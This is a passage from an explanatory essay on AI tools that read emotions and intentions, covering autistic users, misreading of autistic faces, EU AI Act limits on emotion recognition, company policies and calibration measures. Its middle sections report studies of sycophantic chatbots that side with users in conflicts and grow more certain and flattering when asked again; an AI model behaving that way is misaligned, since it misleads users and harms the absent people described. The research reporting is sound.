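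*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) gives the work to non-autistic people instead. Users chat with Julia, an AI character who is direct and takes language literally, as many autistic people do. The user drafts a message, then picks one of three versions the software offers. If that version is ambiguous, Julia asks what it means, and the software explains how her interpretation differed from what the user intended. Other scenarios cover idioms, emoji, and remarks that sound ruder than the speaker meant. For example, "I don't like your idea at all" might be harsh criticism or a neutral statement of opinion. A manager who had practised on such examples might not assume that the employee who wrote "OK." was sulking.

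Giving two readings avoids presenting one guess as fact and works well for teaching someone that a second reading exists. It would help the employee less, because they already knew that the manager's message might be permission or annoyance and wanted to know which was more likely. Listing both without indicating the odds would leave that question unanswered.

After testing NeuroBridge, all twelve non-autistic participants, aged 18 to 34, described autism as a social difference that "needs understanding by others". Most also thought Julia portrayed autism accurately, though as non-autistic people they had little basis for judging this. Haroon and colleagues warn that users may accept an AI's misrepresentation of disabled people just as readily. Autistic advisers had vetted the scenarios, which offers some protection. But the study relied on what participants said after talking to Julia, so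 it can't show whether they would understand a real autistic colleague any better.

### Wanting a direct answer

The autistic adults interviewed by Wohn and colleagues liked specific steps and didn't mind a few comforting words, but they rejected false optimism. One wanted advice that was "more direct, straightforward" and more concise. Another called the default answers "word vomit" that offered fluffy statements instead of things to do.

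If a chatbot hedges badly, for example by saying that a manager's message "could potentially come across as somewhat frustrated", the employee has two unclear messages to interpret. A participant in the TwIPS study said that even slight ambiguity could leave them stuck in a cycle of overthinking.

But a direct answer can still express uncertainty. "I can't tell from this message whether your manager is annoyed" is short, literal and hard to misunderstand. The participant who worried about overthinking also asked for a certainty measure, so at least one user wanted both clear language and a clear statement of doubt. Nobody in these studies asked the other participants whether they wanted both, so we don't know how many would agree.

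The users who most want a definite answer may also be the least able to check it. Dale could compare the tool's explanation with her mother's, but someone with nobody to ask may never find out that an answer was wrong. Several participants in Jang and colleagues' study wanted a chatbot because they had nobody to ask. Their trust could keep growing even if the chatbot were often wrong.

However, heavy use doesn't always mean trust. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups about generative AI with 20 disabled people, eight of them neurodivergent. Many were sceptical of it but kept using it because they needed the help. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"*, Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied their own heavy use. They accepted the risk of errors and bad advice, partly because asking a chatbot was socially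 easier than asking a person. These users already know that AI makes mistakes, so a general warning would not give them new information.

These samples are too small and self-selected to show what autistic people in general want. Even if the 11 people who compared GPT-4 with the disguised student had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share preferring GPT-4 would run from 48 to 98 percent. The recruitment materials mentioned rating chatbots, which would have put off some people who dislike them. Nine of the 11 were women, most had degrees, and none identified as nonverbal. Glazko and colleagues acknowledge that their team, whose members have technical careers and university posts, represents a very small part of the neurodivergent population.

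Larger samples would give better estimates of what users like, but they wouldn't show whether the chatbots were right about other people, because none of these studies asked the people being described. Participants could judge whether an explanation was clear, kind, and consistent with what they already knew. But only Pierce's supervisors, for example, could say whether they had mistaken all those questions for incompetence.

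## What a wrong reading does to the person described

An employee who asks a chatbot what a manager meant by "Fine. Do it your way." has chosen to use it and can ignore the answer. The manager never agreed to be interpreted and will probably never learn that it happened. Even where the law requires a company to tell people that software is judging their emotions, an employee using a chatbot alone is unlikely to mention it. If the chatbot wrongly calls the message hostile, the manager, who knows what it meant, has no chance to correct the mistake.

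People have always discussed their managers behind their backs, and the employee could have shown the message to a colleague instead. But a colleague, unlike the chatbot, may know that this manager answers everyone in five words.

### How a wrong reading can seem to come true

Suppose the manager was relieved, but the chatbot tells the employee that the manager is hostile. The employee stops dropping by the manager's office and sends the next question in a two-line email. The manager finds the email cold and replies just as briefly. The employee pastes in that reply too, so the chatbot now has two curt messages to interpret, along with the employee's account of a tense week.

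The second reply may add no evidence that the manager is hostile, because almost anyone would answer a cold email briefly. Suppose that the chance of hostility was 20 percent before the first message, and that a hostile manager is three times as likely as a friendly one to write so curtly (both numbers are invented). The first message raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or a 43 percent chance. If the employee treats the second reply as new evidence of the same strength, their estimate rises to 69 percent. But if a friendly manager is as likely as a hostile one to answer a cold email briefly, the estimate should stay at 43 percent.

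No study seems to have followed a real working relationship from a tool's label to its consequences, so this chain is a plausible argument rather than a finding. It can stop early, because many people would dismiss the chatbot's answer or ask the manager.

The damage from a wrong reading depends on who has power over whom. If an employee wrongly thinks a manager is hostile, the manager loses some goodwill. But if a manager asks a chatbot whether an employee's "OK." sounds sulky and it wrongly agrees, the employee may get a worse review and never find out why.

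### Who is misread more often

That employee is autistic, which seems to raise the risk of a wrong reading, though not in the same way for every emotion. Foster, Dunn and colleagues (*Discrepancies between feeling and expressing*, *Autism*, 2026) filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults recounting events from their own lives that had made them mildly or strongly happy, sad or angry. The speakers rated how strongly they felt the emotion during filming. Then 379 non-autistic observers watched short, silent clips of the speakers' faces, named the emotion and rated its intensity. Half of the observers didn't know who was autistic. The researchers also used iMotions, the software from the Korean webcam study, to classify each expression as positive, negative or neutral.

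Autistic and non-autistic people reported feeling the emotions about equally strongly. Observers recognised happiness better in non-autistic people, and sadness and anger better in autistic people. They also rated autistic people's sadness and anger as more intense. Telling observers who was autistic made little difference.

The result for anger may reflect a tendency to see anger in autistic faces rather than an ability to recognise it. If observers called 60 percent of autistic faces and 40 percent of non-autistic faces angry, whatever the person felt, they would recognise more of the autistic people's anger without being able to read faces at all. They would also get more of the happy autistic faces wrong. To judge the risk to an autistic colleague, a developer needs to know how often observers see anger in autistic people who aren't angry.

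The software made a different mistake, more often classifying mild autistic expressions as neutral and mild non-autistic ones as positive. Glasses with the same bias would tend to label a mildly pleased autistic colleague as "neutral" and an equally pleased non-autistic colleague as "positive". Neither label would do much harm in one conversation, but over several months the autistic colleague could come to seem less friendly. With only 20 people in each group, a few unusual faces could have affected the results, so a company should repeat the comparison on its own software.

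Observers have trouble both naming an autistic person's feelings and following how they change. In *Do you feel me?*, non-autistic people tracked how strongly narrators felt as the narrators recounted emotional events. They were less accurate when the narrator was autistic, mainly for happy and sad events. The result for sadness is compatible with Foster and colleagues' findings, because people can recognise that someone is sad and still misjudge when the sadness rises and falls.

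*Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably* describes a study by Sheppard and colleagues in which observers misinterpreted autistic people in videos more often than other people, even though a separate group rated the autistic people as generally no less expressive. This is evidence against the common explanation that autistic people are misread because they show less on their faces. Their expressions do differ, however. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record 4,896 expressions of anger, happiness and sadness, and found that autistic and non-autistic faces moved differently. Software trained mostly on non-autistic faces would therefore have been trained on few examples of some of these movements.

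The risk may be lower in writing. Sasson and colleagues reported in 2017 that non-autistic people formed worse first impressions of autistic people from one-minute video clips, and were less interested in getting to know them. The difference disappeared when people read transcripts of the clips instead. The study measured first impressions rather than emotion readings, but it suggests a tool that interprets text could be fairer to autistic people than one that interprets faces.

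Older face software performed poorly on autistic children. *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism* (Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Sighthound on 2,602 video frames of 21 autistic children playing a charades game. The best product labelled 60 percent of the frames correctly, but answering "neutral" every time would have scored 54 percent. No product recognised more than 6 of the 51 angry frames. Two adult raters decided the correct answers. The study shows that these products were unsuitable for these children, but it doesn't show that autism was the reason, because it had no non-autistic children for comparison.

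There is less evidence on race and gender. In *Social-Emotional-Sensory Design Map for Affective Computing Informed by Neurodivergent Experiences*, Zolyomi and Snyder (2021) warn that emotion software is likely to be biased because its training data is unbalanced. They cite racial and gender bias in related facial analysis software but don't measure error rates. The evidence on culture is stronger. Listeners judge emotion less accurately in voices from other cultures, and readers did slightly worse with posts by people unlike themselves.

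None of this gives the error rate of a current model for, say, Black women, and that rate can't be inferred from a good average. If a tool is right 80 percent of the time for nine-tenths of people and 50 percent of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 77 percent.

### When the chatbot has only one side of the story

When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel, it usually has only the user's account, without direct evidence from the other person, such as their face or voice. A young adult interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) worried that "AI can have bias in your favor", and experiments support this concern. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user *sycophancy*.

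Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven models, including GPT-5, sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases on average.

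The researchers then tested how such support affects people by having 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. They instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Participants who chatted with the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point, or roughly 10 percent, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

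In the 2026 version of the study, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues report a larger effect in two experiments with imagined conflicts. Willingness to repair the relationship was 28 percent lower in one and 21 percent lower in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had read a critical one. One possible reason is that agreeable replies mentioned the other person less often and contained less discussion of that person's point of view. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI didn't weaken its effect, so an "AI-generated" label probably does little to protect the person described.

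Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore don't show how much harm an agreeable chatbot does compared with a neutral one. Some of the difference between the agreeable and critical chatbots may come from the critical one making people more apologetic. An apology also isn't always the right outcome, since some users really have been mistreated.

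What people intend may also differ from what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 or a human adviser, but neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. Donating is very different from apologising to a colleague, but it would help to know whether Cheng and colleagues' participants went on to contact the other person.

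Newer models still often side with whoever describes the conflict. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 conflicts, each told once by the person whom Reddit users had cleared and once from the side of the person at fault. The researchers counted how often a model told both people that they weren't in the wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 82 percent of conflicts through its API, the connection that developers use, and in 43 percent on its consumer website. ChatGPT-5.3 instead cleared both sides more often on its consumer site, by 24 percentage points. A company that tests only one version may therefore learn little about the other.

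The models had to give a one-word verdict, and a longer answer might have been more balanced. But if the manager and the employee both consulted a chatbot like this, each could become convinced that the other was to blame.

Judging who is to blame is different from judging what someone feels or means. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) used prompts closer to the employee's question, such as one about a supervisor who had seemed cold in two meetings. The researchers collected 72 replies from GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025 and judged that only nine left the situation open. Their standard was strict, because a reply failed if its advice assumed one interpretation. The models built on the narrator's own suspicion or hope in 36 percent of first-person accounts and 19 percent of accounts about somebody else.

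The assistants didn't always agree with the user. Claude told one worried student that they were "probably reading too much into it". That answer was kinder to the teacher than agreeing would have been, but it had no better evidence behind it.

Asking again can make a wrong reading worse. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 604 ambiguous social episodes and asked about each one four times, without adding any facts. The last question asked for a clearer answer, which would itself produce more certainty, but the models sounded more certain when this question came at the end than when it came first. They also became more favourable towards the narrator. Autistic users who value ChatGPT's patience with repeated questions may therefore get a surer answer the fourth time, at the expense of the person they describe.

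### Compared with the user's own guess

A defender of these tools could accept all this evidence but argue that a tool should be compared with the guess a person would make without it. Without a chatbot, the employee would still wonder about the message and would probably guess what it meant. The manager wouldn't know about that guess either and couldn't correct it. On this view, a tool that makes many mistakes can still be justified if it does less harm than the guesses it replaces.

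This is a strong argument, because some users' guesses are probably worse than the chatbot's. Language models have outperformed human strangers at labelling emotions in posts. Fong and colleagues also cite research showing that people with social anxiety or more symptoms of depression tend to interpret ambiguous situations negatively. If a user takes every short message as anger, even a mediocre tool could spare the manager some unfair suspicion.

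Models may also be less likely than people to assume bad motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares models' answers with those from a study in which 201 people read about an employee who discovered colleagues' misconduct and either reported it or kept quiet. When asked why the employee had acted that way, between 8.5 and 16.3 percent of people, depending on the version of the story, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, mentioned such a motive in at most 1 percent of its answers. Four recent Claude models also rated intent to harm lower than people did in a similar story.

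But one added sentence was enough to reduce this generosity. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned a hostile motive in 55 to 93 percent of its answers, compared with 7 percent or less when they added an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The grudge was a fact in the story, but a user who writes "my manager has resented me since the reorganisation" may only be guessing. The chatbot could then present the user's own suspicion as an independent explanation.

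In that case the defence fails, because the tool repeats the guess and makes it sound more certain. People can drop a private suspicion more easily than one supported by a page of fluent analysis. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair", and an adviser's agreement had a stronger effect on those who thought it more objective. A tool could be slightly more accurate than its users and still do more harm, if they would have ignored their own guesses but act on its answers. The defence also assumes that the employee would otherwise have guessed, but they might have asked the manager.

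The number of users matters too, even if the tool is as accurate as the people whose judgment it replaces. Suppose 100 autistic employees each have ten colleagues, and each colleague independently has a 30 percent chance of wrongly thinking the employee hostile. On average, three colleagues misread each employee, but only about five of the 100 employees are misread by most of their colleagues. If all the colleagues instead rely on the same emotion-reading glasses, which wrongly label 30 of the employees hostile every time because of the shape of their eyebrows, the average is still three colleagues per employee. But all ten colleagues now misread each of those 30 people, so none of them can tell the others that the person is friendly.

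Non-autistic observers share some mistakes, so real colleagues' guesses aren't independent and the difference would be smaller in practice. But a popular model can repeat one bias across millions of users, and switching to a competitor may not help much, because language models often give the same answers. However, a company can correct a shared bias for everyone at once, which nobody can do with millions of private guesses. To find the bias, the company has to ask the people described what they felt.

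Some researchers have designed tools that give the person described a say from the start. Ten couples used *ASIDE* (2026) to revisit an old text-message argument. An AI inferred what each partner had been thinking and feeling, and the partners edited its interpretations separately before reviewing both accounts together. Each partner consented independently, and either could end the session for both.

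Zolyomi and Snyder (2024) went further in *An Emotion Translator* by leaving out the inference. Seven autistic adults and their chosen conversation partners tried a mock-up of a chat app in which people pick their own images to represent their emotions. The autistic participants were wary of technology that is supposed to understand emotions, but saw value in sending these images to non-autistic people. Both designs need the other person's cooperation, which couples and friends may give more readily than managers.

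## Legal limits and the rules companies set for themselves

The employee can paste the manager's message into a chatbot or wear emotion-naming glasses to their next meeting. In the European Union, the glasses may be illegal in that meeting, but the rules on emotion recognition probably don't cover the chatbot.

### What counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their *biometric data*, which is data about the body or how it moves, such as a face, a voice, a way of walking or a typing rhythm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list software that infers emotion from the content of a written text as an example outside this definition. A tool that interprets "Fine. Do it your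 way." as a pasted message is therefore not covered, but one that infers the manager's emotions from their tone in a voicemail of the same words is.

The Act's rules on emotion recognition don't cover some uses that can cause harm. They don't apply when a manager asks a chatbot whether an employee's "OK." sounds sulky, because the chatbot is interpreting text, but a wrong answer could keep the employee from getting a good review. Data protection law may still restrict what an employer does with such messages.

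The Act also leaves out software that only detects an obvious expression or gesture. A tool that stays at level one, the cue, can therefore report that someone is smiling without counting as emotion recognition, but it does count if it concludes that they are happy. Level two is less certain. The European Commission warns developers not to avoid the rules by calling an emotion an attitude, and treats software that finds someone "showing" an angry attitude as emotion recognition. A developer should assume that "looks angry" counts too.

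Lawyers also disagree about what counts as biometric data. Under the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, data is biometric only if it can confirm who someone is. The Commission applies a broader definition to the AI Act, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that, under the Act's own text, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If the narrower definition prevailed, glasses that read expressions but couldn't recognise anybody might not be covered by the rules at all.

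### Which rules apply in December 2026

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Makers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Mainly makers | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

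A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The ban reflects both the power that employers and schools have over people and doubts about the science. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include video calls, job interviews and work done in a car. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'. A maker can't protect an employer by ruling out workplace use in its terms. Good intentions don't protect an employer either, as the Commission's examples of banned systems include one that monitors the emotional tone of a hybrid team's video calls to improve social awareness and prevent conflict.

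Every emotion recognition system that isn't banned is *high-risk*, which means its maker has to manage its risks, document it and test it. A system that shows its result only to the wearer is probably high-risk too, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) put a smartwatch that monitors its owner's mood in this category, even if nobody else sees the reading. The draft doesn't include text-based AI companions as a group, but says one designed to infer emotions from voice or video calls could belong there.

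Article 15 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 13 requires them to include, where appropriate, its performance for the groups of people on whom it will be used. A buyer could then learn whether the glasses work on autistic colleagues. But neither article defines a correct reading, so a maker could report how often its glasses' readings match observers' judgments instead of how often they match what people feel.

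Buyers will have to wait for even that much. The law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

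The amendment didn't postpone the duty to inform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that deployers must tell people about the system by the time it first analyses them, including when it analyses a recording afterwards. A sign, icon or spoken announcement can be enough, and the deployer needn't explain why it is using the system. Breaking the rule can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. So in December 2026, an employer using a lawful pair of glasses must tell people about them, but their manufacturer doesn't yet have to disclose how accurate they are.

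### Wearing the glasses to a meeting

Suppose the employee buys the glasses and wears them to the meeting without asking anyone. The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the European Commission gives an autistic person using emotion recognition as an example. The Act therefore wouldn't require the employee to tell anyone about the glasses at a family dinner. The maker still has to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply.

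Use in a work meeting is much less clearly personal. The Commission counts any "occupational" activity as professional and says exempt use must be both personal and non-professional. The employee could argue that the glasses are a personal aid, like a hearing aid, and that the Commission's example doesn't limit the autistic person to using them at home. But the employee is wearing them to do their job, so relying on the exemption would be risky.

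If the exemption does not apply, either the employer or the employee must be the deployer. The employer didn't choose the glasses and may not know about them, but might become the deployer by approving them. Otherwise the deployer is the employee, who would then be personally responsible for obeying a ban that exists largely to protect employees. The ban's wording contains no exception for a subordinate trying to understand a boss.

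The medical exception could cover the employee's glasses. The Commission's guidelines say it includes emotion recognition that assists autistic employees or improves accessibility for blind or deaf people, and a footnote mentions helping employees understand their colleagues' emotions, which is almost exactly this case. But the guidelines also call for a narrow reading of the exception, and they define "therapeutic uses" as uses of medical devices with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Glasses sold as ordinary consumer electronics wouldn't qualify.

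One way to reconcile the two passages is to say that helping someone follow a conversation isn't therapy, so an assistive tool doesn't need to be a medical device. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the example would exclude most of the tools it appears to describe. But the Commission doesn't say this explicitly, its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

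If the employer supplies the glasses, it is more clearly the deployer, because it decided to use them, and the employee isn't a separate deployer. The employer can't rely on the personal exemption, so it needs the medical exception. The Commission says any use under this exception must be strictly necessary, and suggests a written expert opinion as one safeguard. The employer must consult workers or their representatives where national procedures require it, and can't use the data for any other purpose, such as the manager's appraisal.

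The employer also has to consider whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. Asking the manager to say "yes, go ahead" when they mean yes would be less intrusive and probably more reliable. It may therefore be hard for the employer to show that the glasses are necessary, at least for people who can get colleagues to speak plainly.

Then the employer has to inform everyone in the meeting. It doesn't have to mention autism, but if only one person wears the glasses, colleagues may guess at a diagnosis that the employee wanted to keep private. A general notice that some staff use such devices would reveal less, but it might not be clear enough to satisfy the rule.

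A deaf employee's phone might add "sadness" to the captions of a work call. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, and gives meeting transcription as an example. Even if the ban does cover such products, the deaf employee can make the same argument from the medical exception as the autistic employee.

The ban mentions only emotions, but the European Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read it as covering intentions too. A developer therefore might not avoid the ban by having its product name an intention, such as "wants you to stop", instead of an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this point unsettled.

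Member states can set stricter rules than the AI Act. The Commission notes that they could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. Data protection law also applies. In 2022, three years before the AI Act's ban took effect, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings.

### What the companies decided

Microsoft restricted emotion recognition before the law did. In June 2022 it announced it would remove emotion inference from Azure Face, the face-analysis service it sells to developers. Natasha Crampton, who led its responsible AI work, explained that experts didn't agree on what emotions are, that inferences might not carry over between uses, regions and groups of people, and that the capability raised privacy concerns. Microsoft closed the feature to new customers immediately and gave existing ones a year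 to stop using it.

Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app for blind people, saying the same capabilities can be valuable in controlled accessibility settings. A good argument for the exception is that Microsoft can control how its own app words results, but not how thousands of outside developers word theirs. Describing a friend's face is also less dangerous than screening job applicants. But neither point makes the readings more accurate. If experts can't agree that a face reveals an emotion, a blind user has as much reason to know that as a developer does, and arguably more, because the user can't look at the face to check.

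Google has been more willing to offer emotion labels. Its Cloud Vision service has long given developers separate ratings for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise in a face, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Those ratings express doubt, but Google's Expressive Captions feature shows tags such as "joy" directly to deaf viewers without a likelihood rating.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly address emotion recognition in their rules for customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. This closely follows the EU ban. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 has the same two exceptions but forbids building emotion recognition systems for any setting, not just work and education. A company that wants to build emotion-naming glasses on Claude would therefore need to argue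 that they serve a medical purpose, even for use at a family dinner. Both companies revise these policies, so a developer choosing a model needs to check the current version.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse to infer a speaker's personality or intelligence from the sound of their voice, according to the model's 2024 system card, a document on its risks and safeguards. The company allowed a hedged answer about accent, for which the audio contains real evidence. Personality is a level-five claim, so this is a rare case of a company basing a limit on what the evidence can support.

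### The argument from equal access

Before OpenAI released image input for GPT-4, it tested the feature with Be My Eyes, an app that describes a blind user's surroundings. OpenAI's 2023 system card for the model reports that many users wanted descriptions of the people they met and of faces in social media posts. Sighted people get this information by looking, and nobody expects them to announce it or ask for consent. One could argue that companies hold blind people to a stricter standard when they withhold facial descriptions for being imperfect, since sighted people often misread faces too.

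Critics can accept the principle and still object to a label such as "angry". A sighted person in the meeting sees the manager frown at the laptop, rub their eyes and then smile at a colleague, and can change their mind from one second to the next. The label replaces all of this with somebody else's conclusion. A camera also sends the manager's face to a company's software, which an ordinary glance doesn't do, so it raises a privacy problem even when its description is accurate.

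For blind and deaf users, much of this disagreement disappears if the tool describes the cue instead of naming an emotion. "Frowning at the laptop" or "voice getting louder" is closer to what other people see or hear, and both descriptions fall outside the EU's definition of emotion recognition. They take longer to say than "angry", which matters in a live conversation, so a user may reasonably prefer the short version. A blind person who asks a sighted friend how the manager looks will often hear "a bit annoyed", but the friend can also see the laptop and answer a follow-up question.

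The argument works differently for many autistic users, who can see the frown, so describing it to them adds little. They want to know what it means. They lack the interpretation that non-autistic colleagues form without much effort, though that interpretation may be wrong. Equal access here means access to other people's guesses, so the employee has a fair claim to hear how most colleagues would interpret the manager's frown, provided the tool presents it as their guess.

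## Producing a confidence level that matches the evidence

A confidence level can refer to how colleagues would interpret the manager's frown or to whether the manager is annoyed. These require different data, so a developer needs to decide between them before choosing a method.

### Confidence about what?

A developer whose system reports that "80 percent of observers would say angry" needs labels from many people for each message or recording, with each label stored separately. If the system instead reports that someone is "80 percent likely to be angry", one label per message or recording is enough, but it has to come from the person described. Public collections often include neither kind of label. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 35 collections of emotional speech, and only five included individual listeners' ratings.

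Developers often reduce readers' labels to a majority vote and test the software against that, which can make a model look underconfident even when its confidence exactly matches how many readers agree. Suppose 60 of 100 readers call each message in a set annoyed, and the model assigns "annoyed" a 60 percent probability each time. The majority label is "annoyed" for every message, so the test counts the model as right every time and therefore badly underconfident at 60 percent.

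*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on a task where 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another. The paper used *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A "model" that reported the human vote shares had a calibration error of .25, while an ordinary classifier that picked the wrong answer for about a quarter of the items had a lower error of .14.

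Treating the vote share as the chance that the majority is right is just as risky, and *Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticises the practice. If there are two possible answers and each observer independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority of five is right 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98 percent of the time. The typical vote share stays near 60 percent regardless of the number of observers. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of underconfidence across 39 collections of human labels, with an average calibration error of 12 percentage points. More elaborate methods, which estimate each labeller's reliability, tended to be overconfident.

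The share of observers who vote for an emotion could easily overstate the probability that the person feels it, because observers share assumptions about what an emotion such as anger looks like and so don't make mistakes independently. Without self-reports, a developer can't know whether to adjust the vote share up or down.

### Ambiguous messages and unfamiliar ones

A model's prediction can be uncertain because the case is ambiguous or because the model's training data was limited. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) uses the standard terms for these, *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. More training data won't remove aleatoric uncertainty. For example, readers would disagree about the emotion behind "Fine. Do it your way." however many messages the model had been trained on. Epistemic uncertainty can arise when an autistic person's face moves in ways that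 were rare in the training videos.

Both kinds of uncertainty can produce the same 50–50 answer, but a tool should respond to them differently. If observers really would split evenly, "people would disagree about this" is a correct and useful level-two answer. If the split only reflects the model's lack of information, it isn't evidence about observers, and the tool should say it can't tell. Franc and Paplham propose a predictor that answers ambiguous cases but abstains when it estimates that it would do much worse than a predictor using the true probabilities. They illustrate it on a simple numerical problem with ten training examples. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty in a chatbot would be much harder.

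Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, are both reasons to hold back a claim about what the manager feels. More training data can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but asking the user for background can, because it adds to the input.

### Measuring disagreement

*Entropy* measures how divided a group of observers is. If p_k is the share who choose emotion k, then

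H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one of five listeners chooses neutral, two choose angry and two choose sad. The shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 1.52 bits. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, and 1.58 if listeners split evenly among the three emotions.

Suppose a model assigns 5 percent to neutral, 90 percent to angry and 5 percent to sad. The listeners chose no emotion more often than angry, so a test that looks only at the top choice could count the model as correct. But the model's entropy is 0.57 bits, far lower than the listeners', and it assigns only 5 percent to an emotion that two of them heard.

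*Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far apart two such distributions are. To calculate it, average the listeners' shares p and the model's probabilities q to get a middle distribution m, which here is neutral 12.5 percent, angry 65 percent and sad 22.5 percent. Then subtract the average entropy of p and q from the entropy of m:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2 = 1.26 − (1.52 + 0.57) / 2 ≈ 0.22

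The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no emotion in common. Matching the listeners' entropy alone isn't enough. A model that answered happy 40 percent, surprised 40 percent and disgusted 20 percent would have the same entropy, 1.52 bits, but a divergence of 1.

Five listeners are also too few to reliably estimate what share of people would hear each emotion. When two out of five choose "angry", the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all listeners who would choose it runs from about 5 to 85 percent. A developer who wants to tell users that "about 40 percent of people would hear anger" needs a much larger panel, at least for the examples used in testing.

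### How closely language models match observers

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, compared the language models GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with human observers in this way. Each model labelled 2,000 Reddit comments and rated 2,000 sentences from a second collection, 40 times per text, giving 640,000 responses in all. For each comment, a model's distribution was the share of its responses that named each of 28 categories. Three to five people had labelled each comment.

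The average divergence from the human labels ranged from .45 for Qwen to .59 for Claude. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model trained on labels from the same Reddit collection, had a divergence of .30. The four larger models' uncertainty was also only weakly related to disagreement among people. The correlation between human and model entropy was .20 to .24 for these models, compared with .47 for RoBERTa. A tool that warned users of ambiguity whenever its own answers varied would therefore often warn them about the wrong messages.

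Three of the four models chose "disapproval" far too often, by 16 to 27 percentage points, and "neutral" too rarely. This bias could be especially harmful to an employee who already suspects that the manager is annoyed, because it could reinforce the suspicion. The fourth model, Qwen, chose "neutral" too often. Inoshita and colleagues attribute its lower divergence to this caution, which avoids large errors, rather than to a better grasp of how people respond. All four models matched people best on emotions with obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and did poorly on approval, which readers usually have to infer from context.

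These divergences are probably larger than a typical user would encounter. The sample deliberately included many comments on which no two people agreed, which made up 25 percent of it but only 6 percent of the full collection. Even another group of people wouldn't have reached zero, because two panels of three to five people rarely give identical labels. RoBERTa also had the advantage of training on this collection, possibly including some of the same comments. The four language models were small or inexpensive, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. But hard cases don't explain the whole gap, because the language models still diverged from people by .31 to .56 on comments where all the labellers agreed, compared with .10 for RoBERTa.

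### Correcting the numbers afterwards

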